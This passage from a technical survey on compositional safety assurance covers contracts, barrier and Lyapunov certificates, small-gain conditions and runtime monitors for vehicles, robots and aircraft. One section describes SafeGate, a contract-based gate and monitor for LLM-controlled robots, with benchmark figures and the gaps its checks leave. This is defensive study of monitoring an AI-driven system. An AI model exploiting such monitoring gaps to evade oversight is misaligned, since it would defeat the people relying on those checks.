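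(*A* and *A*′) or (*A* and not *G*) or (*A*′ and not *G*′).

The last two cases never arise when the modules work correctly, because in each a module breaks its guarantee while its assumptions hold. Including them lets the calculation remove one module's assumption when the other module guarantees it. For example, if perception guarantees complete reports in clear air, and planning assumes complete reports, the pair needs to assume only clear air.

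Engineers use the third operation, the quotient, to work out what a missing module must guarantee. They start with a target contract for the whole system, (*A*, *G*), and the contract of the module they already have, (*A*′, *G*′). If *A* holds and the existing module meets *G*′, the missing module must ensure both the target guarantee *G* and the conditions *A*′ that the existing module needs.

Suppose the car's manufacturer has perception and planning but no brakes. If the brakes take *t* seconds to respond and deliver *a* m/s², the car stops in time from 20 m/s when

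20(0.3 + *t*) + 200/*a* ≤ 60.

A response time of 0.2 s requires a deceleration of 4 m/s², while brakes that deliver 6 m/s² could take about a second to respond. The manufacturer could send this inequality to several suppliers and let each choose its own balance between response time and deceleration.

These operations are harder to compute automatically than they look from the formulas. The contract for a whole car should describe roads and obstacles, without the messages between its modules. But software cannot simply delete the messages from the formulas, because that would lose information about how the modules constrain each other. The contract tool Pacti could already remove such internal variables from contracts that do not involve time. Narter and colleagues extend it to contracts in GR(1), or Generalized Reactivity (1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract can specify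 what is true at the start, what is always true, and what happens infinitely often.

The example is an emergency-braking system with mostly illustrative numbers. A supervisor measures the distance *d* to an obstacle in metres and commands a speed, which the vehicle follows to within 0.5 m/s. The situation is urgent when the obstacle is within 10 m, a warning applies from 10 to 15 m, and the way counts as clear beyond 15 m.

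When the way is clear, the supervisor may command any speed from *d*/10 to *d*/5 m/s, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres. But the vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. With an obstacle 16 m away, the supervisor could command 1.6 m/s, and the vehicle's contract would not apply. Neither contract includes a restriction to prevent this, but when the tool composed them, it added the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the way is clear.

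This in effect assumes that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 m away, which would rarely be true on a road. The paper's bounds imply that a car approaching a stationary obstacle from 20 m or more still has at least 15.5 m left a second later, so it cannot skip that range between one measurement and the next. Designers who saw the new assumption would probably change one of the contracts, perhaps by letting the vehicle accept slower commands.

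To compute the quotient, Narter and colleagues kept the vehicle's contract and asked what any supervisor would have to do to meet two targets: the vehicle's speed in the next second should leave at least 1 m of clearance, and the car should keep making progress when the way is clear. Using the tool, they found that the speed command must never exceed *d* − 1.5 m/s, which includes an extra 0.5 m/s for the vehicle's tracking error, and must repeatedly reach 2 m/s when the way is clear. The existing supervisor already met these requirements. Calculating the composition and the quotient took less than a second in total.

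The tool may find stricter assumptions than necessary, or weaker guarantees than the modules provide. No unsound result appeared in 16,000 random tests, but on the less trivial problems the procedure for deriving assumptions gave the exact answer only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the procedure for guarantees. Running time can also grow quickly with the number of internal yes-or-no variables. In one set of tests, it rose from 0.06 seconds with two variables to 27 seconds with six, and exceeded ten minutes with eight.

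### What consistent contracts can omit

These calculations can use only what the contracts state. In the stopping example, perception has to report every real obstacle, but its contract doesn't forbid it from reporting obstacles that don't exist. If it reports one on a motorway, the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the lorry behind may run into it, even though every module has fulfilled its contract and every link argument is correct. The quotient would not reveal the problem either, because the target requires only that the car stop in time.

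McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that contract theory gives no insight into how a system behaves, so specialists still have to check that the contracts are complete. For this check, they refer to a companion method that combines contracts with simulation and was developed for an autonomous ferry.

Kelly argues that a modular safety case can deal with the behaviour of the whole system, but that it needs separate argument modules about how the parts interact. The report includes C. H. Pygott's template argument for aircraft electronics, which involves looking for these interactions at moments such as start-up and shutdown.

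In one of Pygott's examples, a program that starts quickly reports a slower one as failed because the slower one has not begun to communicate. The computer could use up much of its spare capacity this way before anything has broken. In another example, a program that supplies data to the engine manager shuts down first, and the engine manager runs up uncontrollably. Contracts written for normal flight could easily omit both cases. Once an analyst notices such a case, it is fairly simple to add an assumption about it.

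Differences in context are another difficulty. The argument for a computer platform may refer to operating system modes that the argument for an application never mentions. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the two contexts can differ, but that the platform's claim must support the application's claim wherever the latter is meant to hold, and that both contexts must be able to be true at once. They still list context compatibility as a problem needing more work.

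### Do modules make changes cheaper?

There is plenty of cost to save. According to the thesis *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-critical Systems*, developing a safety case can often cost more than developing the system. Kelly estimates how far changes would spread through a safety case of 14 argument modules for a shared aircraft computer:

| Change | Argument modules to write or revise | Existing modules left alone |
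|---|---|---|
| Modify one application | The argument for that application | 13 |
| Add an application | A new argument for it, plus those on the configuration and on interactions between applications | 12 |
| Introduce a new type of hardware | The hardware argument and any others that address hardware directly | The rest |

These results hold only if the revised modules keep their interfaces, and some changes spread further. In a smaller example with four argument modules, a new method of managing memory creates new ways for applications to interfere with each other and could affect all four modules. Kelly inferred these effects from the structure of the safety case and did not measure them on a project.

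Other work mostly addresses whether the approach is feasible. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) generated safety arguments from contracts and tested the approach on a separately developed component reused in a wheel loader. *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases* (Borg, Blom and colleagues, 2019) proposes using contracts and modular safety cases to keep up with frequent software releases. McGeorge and Glomsrud argue that engineers can reuse an argument module without further work if its assumptions have not changed, but they do not measure the saving.

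Fenn and colleagues describe a trial which found that making more claims public makes an argument module easier to reuse but gives engineers more claims to check when the module changes. They recommend keeping the number of public claims as small as possible.

Even when a change stays within one module, assuring that module again can take a lot of work. If the manufacturer retrains the example car's perception network, it has to show that the network still detects every obstacle at 60 m and reports it within 0.3 s, which is probably much harder than rechecking the stopping distance.

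The saving also depends on the certification authority. Kelly notes that the certification process would have to recognize contracts that still hold, so that changing one module does not trigger a review of the entire safety case.

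## Mathematical certificates for modules and how they combine

The stopping calculation for the example car covers only full braking from a known speed, whereas a barrier function can cover every manoeuvre the controller might make.

### Barrier functions

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle and moving at *v* metres per second, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs *v*²/12 metres to stop. As before, the barrier function is the distance left over:

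*h* = *d* − *v*²/12.

A barrier function has to meet three conditions:

- *h* is positive in every state in which the system may start.
- *h* is negative in every unsafe state. If the car reaches the obstacle while still moving, *d* is zero and *h* is −*v*²/12.
- While the controller is in charge, *h* can fall only at a rate that shrinks to zero as *h* does. A common version is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*, where *k* is a positive constant.

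The third condition implies that *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−*kt*). The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so *h* stays positive and the car never enters an unsafe state. Engineers only have to check the rate of change of *h* in each state.

At a constant speed, the gap closes while the stopping distance stays the same, so *h* falls by *v* metres each second. With *k* = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s can hold its speed until *h* falls to 20 m, when it is 53 m from the obstacle. It must then start to brake, gently at first. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap, so *h* stops falling and the controller can always meet the third condition. On a wet road where the car can manage only 3 m/s², *h* keeps falling at *v*/2 even under full braking. The proof fails there because it assumes enough grip, as the braking contract does.

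Some authors reverse the signs, so that unsafe states have high values. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) does this for systems that move in discrete steps, and notes that a barrier function exists exactly when the system is safe. That function may still be very hard to find.

### Lyapunov functions and the problem of size

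A system can avoid every unsafe state and still perform poorly, for example by swinging back and forth around its target speed. The matching certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. For trucks in a platoon, it might measure how uneven their spacing is. If the function always falls towards zero, the spacing evens out after a disturbance.

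A single certificate function quickly becomes impractical as a system grows. If three numbers describe a truck and engineers examine ten values of each, one truck has 1,000 combinations and five trucks together have 10¹⁵. Neural networks do not avoid this growth in general. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, explains that the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. The growth is only polynomial if the function is a sum of terms that each involve only a small subsystem. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also describes a single certificate for a large network of subsystems as intractable, and recommends building one from the subsystems' certificates.

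### The small-gain condition

Suppose two trucks each adjust their speed to the gap between them. *V*₁ and *V*₂ measure how far each truck is from where it should be, and the suppliers prove these inequalities:

d*V*₁/d*t* ≤ −*V*₁ + *g*₁₂*V*₂

d*V*₂/d*t* ≤ −*V*₂ + *g*₂₁*V*₁

The first term on the right means that a truck's error shrinks toward zero if the other truck is where it should be. The second term limits how much the other truck's error can affect this truck's error. The constants *g*₁₂ and *g*₂₁ are called gains.

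To get one function for the pair, add the two with a positive weight *c*, so that *V* = *V*₁ + *cV*₂. The inequalities then give

d*V*/d*t* ≤ −(1 − *cg*₂₁)*V*₁ − (*c* − *g*₁₂)*V*₂.

*V* always falls if both brackets are positive, which requires *c* to be more than *g*₁₂ and less than 1/*g*₂₁. Such a weight exists exactly when *g*₁₂*g*₂₁ < 1. This is the small-gain condition for two modules, which means that an error must shrink each time it goes round the loop.

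With gains of 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.4, so the pair passes, and any weight between 0.5 and 1.25 works. If the second truck's supplier then releases an update that makes the truck react more sharply to the first, *g*₂₁ might rise from 0.8 to 2.4. The second truck would still meet its own inequality with the new gain. It would also settle as quickly as before if the first truck held steady, so a test of the second truck alone might find nothing wrong. But the product would now be 1.2, and no weight would work. If the trucks affected each other as strongly as the inequalities permit, their errors would double about every seven seconds.

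If the test fails, the two certificates no longer prove anything about the pair. The pair may still be stable, because the gains are upper limits and the real influence may be weaker. A module's certificate therefore has to state the module's gain as well as its behaviour in isolation. If the first truck's gain stays at 0.5, the manufacturer can accept any update to the second truck that keeps its gain below 2, without reopening the first truck's certificate.

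Larger systems have more loops, and the right test depends on how the influences combine. Suppose each of three modules affects the other two with a gain of 0.6. The product around any loop is at most 0.36, which is below 1, but if the influences add up, each module receives 1.2 times the error its neighbours share, and the errors can grow. Checking every loop separately is enough if each module's inequality depends only on its most influential neighbour. If the influences add up, a simple sufficient test is that the gains acting on each module total less than 1.

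### Learning one function per module

Engineers usually have to devise Lyapunov functions case by case. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, instead train two neural networks for each module, one to control it and one to serve as its Lyapunov function. The value of a module's Lyapunov function must fall at a set rate whenever it is at least as large as each neighbour's value multiplied by a factor below 1.

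This is enough because the module with the largest value in the network exceeds all its neighbours' reduced values, so its value must fall. The largest error therefore always shrinks, and this brings the others down because none can exceed it. Each module needs information only about its immediate neighbours.

That makes the functions reusable. In a platoon of five trucks, the middle three each have one truck ahead and one behind, so they can share a controller and a Lyapunov function. A longer platoon only adds trucks in that position. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on five trucks and on four drones in a square, then simulated 100 trucks and 100 drones without further training. At that size, their controllers had the smallest tracking errors of the methods tested, up to 75% below those of reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward.

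The smaller tests suggest why separate functions help. A reinforcement-learning method guided by a single Lyapunov function for the whole system scored highest on five small power grids, with 2,235 points against the modular method's 2,027. But it scored 707 against 2,055 on the five trucks and 41 against 1,714 on the four drones. According to the paper, a correct function for the whole system becomes too hard to find, and a wrong one misleads the training.

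However, Zhang and colleagues trained their functions on sampled states and did not verify them between the samples. They acknowledge that these are only candidate Lyapunov functions. The theorem's guarantee depends on the functions meeting the conditions everywhere, so it does not certify the 100 trucks. The simulations show that the controllers work well, but they are not a certificate either.

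### Training from counterexamples

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) add the missing verification in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. They also aim for a stronger property, string stability, which means disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. Without string stability, a slight slowdown at the front of a platoon can bring the vehicles at the back to a halt.

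Their inequality limits each module's value at the next time step:

*V*ᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ *γ*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ(now) + *ψ*|*d*ᵢ|,

where the sum covers the module and its neighbours, *d*ᵢ is the outside disturbance, and *ψ* is a constant. The weights *γ*ᵢⱼ for each module add up to at most 1 − *ε*, for some small positive *ε*. Apart from the disturbance, the largest value in the network shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − *ε* at each step. In the long run it cannot exceed *ψ*/*ε* times the largest disturbance, however many vehicles there are. The training software rescales the weights to the right total, so the small-gain condition holds automatically.

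The rest of the inequality still has to hold in every state, and the method uses counterexamples to achieve this:

1. Train the controllers, Lyapunov functions and weights together, starting from 30,000 sampled examples.
2. Run a neural-network verifier, which reasons about whole ranges of states at once, to search for any state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, add 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and return to the first step.

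The altered copies help the networks learn the right behaviour around the bad state, not just at that point. Training stops when the verifier finds no more violations. Training took two rounds for a platoon of automated and human-driven vehicles, three for a drone formation and six for a small power grid.

The verifier checks a neural-network model of how the vehicles move, so the result applies to the real vehicles only if the conditions hold with a margin that covers the model's error. Zhou and colleagues measure the largest error on a grid of states and add an allowance for the states in between. The allowance depends on how abruptly the real vehicle's behaviour can change between similar states, and they assume that engineers know this limit from physics. That assumption is reasonable for a drone but harder to justify for a human driver. The guarantee also covers only a bounded range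 of states.

Verification is slow, so the method sorts modules into groups with the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours, and verifies one representative of each. The table compares this with training and verifying every module, under a four-hour limit.

| System | Size | Every module | Representatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed platoon | 10 vehicles | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
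| Mixed platoon | 50 vehicles | Over 4 hours | 18 minutes |
| Drone formation | 6 drones | Over 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Drone formation | 20 drones | Over 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Power grid | 10 inverters | Over 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Power grid | 50 inverters | Over 4 hours | 18 minutes |

The time barely changes with size because the larger systems repeat the same few arrangements. This shortcut would not help much with a single car, because its perception, planning and braking modules are all different.

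Another test added five vehicles to a verified platoon of five. Reusing the old certificates cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61, but total time fell only from 1,868 seconds to 1,653 because most of it was spent on training. Reuse works only if the original vehicles do not respond to the new ones, as when each vehicle responds only to the one ahead. If they do respond, the new vehicles create new loops and the old certificates are no longer enough.

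In simulation, the largest amplification from one vehicle to the next under a strong, slow disturbance was 4.6 with the original controller, 1.12 with the 2023 method and 0.993 with the new method. If every vehicle amplified the disturbance by a factor of 1.12, it would about triple over ten vehicles.

Messages between real vehicles also arrive late, and these inequalities do not account for that delay. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends learned certificates to large systems with delays.

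Verification remains the bottleneck. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that checking a common type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Its software divides the states into regions where the network is linear, listing them more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and checks each region. When engineers know the exact equations of motion, the software uses them directly and needs no margin for modelling error. Smaller networks are still generally easier to check, which is another reason to give each module its own.

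### Combining barrier functions

Modules that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, so combining their barrier functions requires a similar condition. *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems* (Lyu, Xu and Hong, 2020) gives such a condition for two modules. It rescales one of the two barrier functions and uses the smaller of the two resulting values as the barrier function for the pair. In the paper's example, the gains are 0.96 and 0.64, and their product of about 0.61 satisfies the condition.

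The example also shows that engineers must choose the bounds carefully. Each module has to keep its own value, *x*₁ or *x*₂, from going negative. But the bound on module 2's influence depends only on the size of *x*₂, so module 2 can have a large effect on module 1 even when *x*₂ is well above zero. If *x*₁ is 0.1, *x*₂ is 5 and there is no outside disturbance, *x*₁ initially falls at about 1.3 per second and becomes negative within a tenth of a second, even though the gains pass.

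Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, use a bound without this gap. In their theorem, a module affects the limits on its neighbours only when its own barrier function is negative, so only shortfalls can spread. Suppose module 1's shortfall is at most 0.5 times module 2's worst shortfall, and module 2's is at most 0.8 times module 1's worst. If module 2's worst shortfall were 2 m, module 1's could be at most 1 m, which would limit module 2's to 0.8 m, a contradiction. Repeating the argument shrinks the limit to zero, so the only shortfalls left are those caused by the starting state or an outside disturbance. If the 0.8 were 2.4, the limits would grow each round and the argument would give no bound.

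For larger systems, the theorem requires the gains around every loop to shrink a shortfall. Some earlier versions imposed a similar requirement while every module was safe. Dropping the earlier requirement helps with controllers that act only near an obstacle, such as those that push robots apart when they come within a set distance of each other.

*From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) deals with random disturbances and applies its method to a network of 100 connected oscillators. The functions for individual modules don't guarantee safety until they are combined into one function, which gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given time.

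### What composition gives up

The combined functions can fail to certify systems that are in fact safe. One reason is that a gain records how strong an influence is but not its direction. Suppose two errors follow these equations:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ − 2*x*₁

The small-gain test fails on the two separate errors because both gains, measured by the size of each error, are 2, and their product is 4. But the errors' influences on each other have opposite signs and cancel in the sum *x*₁² + *x*₂², which always falls. If both errors start between −0.7 and 0.7, the sum starts at no more than 0.98, so neither error can reach 1. The function 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂² is therefore a valid barrier function for the pair.

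The shape of the unsafe region can also be a problem. Both Alavi and colleagues and *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Interconnected Control Systems* (2020) build it by combining a separate region for each module. This works well for a set of tanks that must not all overflow at once, but poorly for collisions, which depend on the distance between robots. If two robots share a 100 m corridor, each can be anywhere in it when they collide, so a single region built this way would have to include every pair of positions, even those with the robots at opposite ends.

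In return for these restrictions, Alavi and colleagues need only samples of how each module behaves, not its equations, provided that raising a module's state or inputs never lowers its next state. Instead of multiplying gains, they also test all the influences together with a matrix condition, which can allow opposite influences to cancel.

Functions based on the distance between robots handle collisions more naturally, but the proof may still require wide margins. Wang and colleagues require robots to start pushing apart at a distance greater than (1 + *Nλ*)/(2*λ*) times the minimum separation, where *N* is the number of robots and *λ* is the strength of the push between robots relative to the push away from obstacles. If *λ* is 0.5 and the robots must stay 1 m apart, four robots must start pushing apart at more than 3 m, and ten at more than 6 m. Ten robots in a narrow warehouse might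 not have room for this, even if they could operate safely with smaller margins.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each robot a Lyapunov function for reaching its goal and a barrier function that also takes in the states of nearby robots. Their barrier condition has the form

d*h*ᵢ/d*t* ≥ Σⱼ *μ*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ,

where the weights on the other robots' functions cannot be negative. If robot *i* reaches the edge of its safe region while the others are still safe, the right-hand side is at least zero, so *h*ᵢ cannot fall any further. This needs no small-gain condition, however large the weights are. The method guided four simulated robots past three obstacles, and the paper also applies it to a platoon with a leader and three followers.

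This reduces modularity somewhat. Each robot's barrier function now depends on its neighbours' positions, so the function's rate of change depends on how they move. A new controller for one robot can therefore invalidate its neighbours' certificates as well as its own.

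## Turning a certificate's assumptions into monitors

The barrier function and the written argument for the example car's brakes both assume enough tyre grip. For the car to check this assumption while it drives, engineers need a way to derive a working monitor from the certificate.

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby begins by writing the safety case as a theorem:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", so here the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and the design *S* together prove the requirement *R*. For the brakes, *S* is the design of the braking system, and *R* is a deceleration of 6 m/s² within 0.2 s of a request. The assumptions include that the road has enough friction and that requests arrive intact.

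Rushby argues that engineers can write down each doubt about safety as a further assumption, because such doubts mostly concern facts. He was responding to some advocates of safety cases who would rather express doubt by weakening the conclusion with a word such as "presumably". Once an assumption is written down, engineers can ask what evidence supports it, what might make it false and what would happen if it were. They can also ask whether the system could check it during operation, so every assumption is a candidate for monitoring.

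### Assumptions, anomalies and safety properties

The most direct kind of monitoring checks an assumption itself, but this is not always possible. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. The unit that measures the aircraft's speed and motion restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart software assumed that at most one would be faulty. The unit then sent out essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions as the autopilot responded. A monitor could not simply have counted the faulty accelerometers. Rushby points out that tolerating faults would be easy if engineers could always detect a faulty component.

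An alternative is to monitor for anomalies, or behaviour that is unusual for the system. The idea comes from computer security, where a program that starts behaving differently may have a virus. Security tools often work out a program's normal behaviour by analysing its code. This does not help with a false assumption built into the code, because the analysis would treat its effects as normal. Rushby suggests learning normal behaviour from test runs instead. Engineers could record which relations between variables always held during testing, or the order of the program's steps, and have a monitor raise an alarm when either changes.

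An anomaly may only mean that the system is in a situation nobody tested. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a major upset when their displays went blank. The display system had a built-in check that treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, so it reset even though the roll rate was real. The check depended on its own assumption about plausible roll rates, which failed when the pilots most needed their instruments.

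Rushby's third kind of monitoring checks whether the system is behaving safely. Basing these checks on the software's own requirements gains little for critical software. Developers have already tested flight-control code very thoroughly against its detailed requirements, so it seldom violates them. Serious problems tend to arise at the level of the whole system, while each piece of software still meets its requirements.

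An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had this kind of problem. Over Europe, two of its engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, and the tanks for the other two were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, but not enough to ground the aircraft. The computer judged healthier could no longer send anything over the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup systems did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew landed at Amsterdam.

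Rushby traces the incident to faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked the computers against those requirements would have detected no fault. A monitor for the whole fuel system could have checked that the tanks feeding the engines never fell below a minimum level, without needing any information about data buses.

### Why a monitor needs deadlines

The A340's fuel system failed by not acting, and failures of this kind are harder to monitor. A monitor observes only what has happened so far, so it can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties, in the terms used earlier for circular contracts. If the property is that the pumps eventually run, no record of idle pumps can show a violation, because the pumps might still start later.

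Adding a deadline solves this. "The pumps run at least once an hour" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment. Control systems nearly always have to act within a time limit, so engineers can usually find a suitable deadline.

Translating the deadline into code still requires care. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues give an example from collision avoidance in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. Many aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B. These reports can be wrong or forged, so an automatic avoidance system may manoeuvre on them only after a second sensor has confirmed them. One requirement is to repeat this confirmation every ten seconds, an interval based on two aircraft approaching each other at up to 600 knots.

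The monitoring language RTLola expresses the requirement as a count of the confirmations in the last ten seconds, with an alarm if the count is zero. But the example code calculates the count only once every ten seconds. Two confirmations can therefore be nearly 20 seconds apart without an alarm, if one comes just after the start of a ten-second period and the other just before the end of the next. In that time, two aircraft closing at 600 knots get about six kilometres closer. Calculating the count every second would limit the longest gap without an alarm to less than 11 seconds.

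### Finding monitors in a safety argument

Rushby recommends taking the properties to monitor from the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, turn this into a procedure:

1. For each claim or piece of evidence in the safety case, ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it.
2. Describe the counter-evidence that would show it had happened.
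3. Decide what to monitor to find that counter-evidence, how to judge the results, and what value should trigger a response.

They apply it to the object detector of a driverless car. The table shows some of the results.

| What the safety case relies on | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | The rate per 1,000 miles is 10% above the rate in testing |
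| The tests cover the conditions on the road | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range used in testing |
| The test vehicle matches the real one | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notification of any modification |
| The detector's software went through the approved process | Software version | An unapproved version is running |
| The camera is calibrated | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |

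Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count both software on the car and office procedures, such as reading maintenance records, as run-time monitors. A trigger indicates that the safety case no longer describes the car accurately, and someone then has to investigate, but the car may still be safe. In their example, the detector comfortably exceeded its safety requirement in testing, so a miss rate 10% above the test result would still meet the requirement.

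The first row is hard to implement. A car that misses a pedestrian makes no record of the miss, so a second sensor or people reviewing recordings, for example, must supply the count. Detecting a 10% change also requires a lot of driving. Suppose the detector missed two pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing. Even if that rate hasn't changed, there is about a one-in-three chance of three or more misses in any given 1,000 miles. Over 200,000 miles, the expected count is 400, and chance alone would seldom push the actual count 10% higher. The monitor can therefore reveal a problem with the fleet, but it cannot protect a particular pedestrian.

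The procedure documents the reason for every monitor and shows which claims have no monitor. However, engineers can use it to challenge only what the safety case contains. For the A340, it would have worked if the safety case had included the claim that the healthier computer can send commands to the pumps, but not if everyone had taken that for granted. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with simplified examples and leave trials by independent engineers to future work.

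### Compiling contracts into monitors

Software can generate a monitor from a contract written in formal logic. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. Engineers use the ROS Contract Language to write a contract for each node, and a tool called VANDA compiles the contracts into monitors.

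The case study is a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. Its software has four nodes, which estimate the rover's position, navigate, measure radiation and make decisions. The radiation node guarantees that it reports green for readings below 120, orange from 120 up to 250, and red at 250 or above. The decision node assumes that it receives one of these colours. It guarantees that it orders an inspection at any point the rover has reached but not yet inspected, and that it sends the rover back to the exit if the report is orange or red.

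To compile the guarantee about inspections, VANDA uses the fact that "if *a* then *b*" is true whenever *a* is false or *b* is true. The monitor checks that at least one of these holds:

- The rover is not at point *i*.
- The rover has already inspected point *i*.
- The decision node orders an inspection of point *i*.

If none of them holds, the monitor publishes an error message that the rest of the robot can act on. The researchers first had to make the decision node publish some of its internal information, such as which point the rover had reached. The monitors added negligible time to the mission, averaged over 30 runs.

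The monitors supplement the verification that Luckcuck and colleagues carry out separately on each node. They checked the decision node exhaustively with a model checker and tested navigation in 47 simulated trips. On average the rover stopped 21 cm from its target, within their 25 cm tolerance, and they concluded that the node meets its contract. But the worst trip ended 43 cm away. The monitor for this node might not catch such an error, because it relies on the rover's own estimate of its position, which could also be wrong.

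VANDA compiles only guarantees into monitors, although Rushby's theorem is a reason to start with assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that one node's assumption usually follows from another node's guarantee, so monitoring both would duplicate work. For example, the radiation node guarantees that the decision node receives one of the three colours. But no node guarantees the assumptions about the environment. If a node breaks its guarantee, the alarm does not show whether the node is faulty or the environment has violated one of the node's assumptions. They suggest adding monitors for environmental assumptions in future work.

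The contracts also guarantee only that each node will eventually produce its output, so until engineers add deadlines, a monitor cannot detect a violation when a node stops sending messages.

### Contracts for robots that take spoken or written orders

The rover's contracts can stay the same because its job never changes, but a household robot controlled by a language model may get a different job with every command. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which writes a new contract for each task.

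A language model first lists the hazards of the command, using descriptions of the scene, the user and the robot. SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information. If it authorises the command, it fills in the templates to produce a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot at once.

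For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", an invariant might require the cup to stay sealed. A guard might require the robot to confirm who the recipient is before handing over the cup, and an abort condition might be that someone comes too close while the robot is moving. SafeGate checks the robot's plan against the contract before the robot starts. During the task, it checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt.

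Obi and colleagues tested the decision to authorise on a benchmark of 230 commands, some deliberately ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with the language model GPT-4o on its own. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard also used GPT-4o.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |
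| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

SafeGate did less well on the ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It asked for 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

These figures don't measure the contract monitor, because the benchmark ends before the robot moves. The evidence for the monitor comes from trials on a real robot, and the paper reports only that the monitor was useful in them. The design has two clear weaknesses. If the language model misses a hazard, the contract contains no condition for it. The checks also happen only before and after each action, so a child could walk up to the robot and away again during a long movement without triggering any of them.

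### ModelPlex: from a proof to the real system

A proof about a model applies to the real system only while the system behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor from the model to check whether the system matches it.

Their main example is a water tank. A controller measures the water level *x* and sets the flow *f* into the tank, where a negative flow drains it. It does this at least once every *ε* seconds, and the level must never exceed a maximum *m*. The model allows the controller to choose any inflow up to

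*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*,

so that even if this flow continues for the full *ε* seconds, the tank does not overflow. A theorem prover can confirm that if the level starts in the safe range, it stays there in every possible run of the model.

The real controller may be a different program, and the real valve may stick. A monitor could simply check that *x* is no more than *m*, but when that check fails the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex compares each measurement with the one before it and asks whether the model could have made the same change. For the tank, this requires that:

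- the flow was within the limits the model allows at the earlier level;
- the new level equals the earlier level plus the flow multiplied by the time that has passed;
- no more than *ε* seconds have passed, and neither level is negative.

If the earlier level was safe and the check passes, the new level is safe too, because the proof covers every change the model can make from a safe level. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a formal safety model for driverless cars, says the new state "inherits the safety proof". ModelPlex derives the conditions automatically and proves that they are sufficient. People who write them by hand can easily make mistakes, such as checking the new level but forgetting the old one.

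Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, it now contains 9, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The highest permitted inflow is therefore 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, one monitor rejects the command before it reaches the valve. If it commands 0.4, the tank should contain 9.8 litres two seconds later. If the tank contains 10 instead, it has not overflowed, but perhaps the valve opens too far. Another monitor reports that the system no longer fits the model, which means the proof no longer applies to it.

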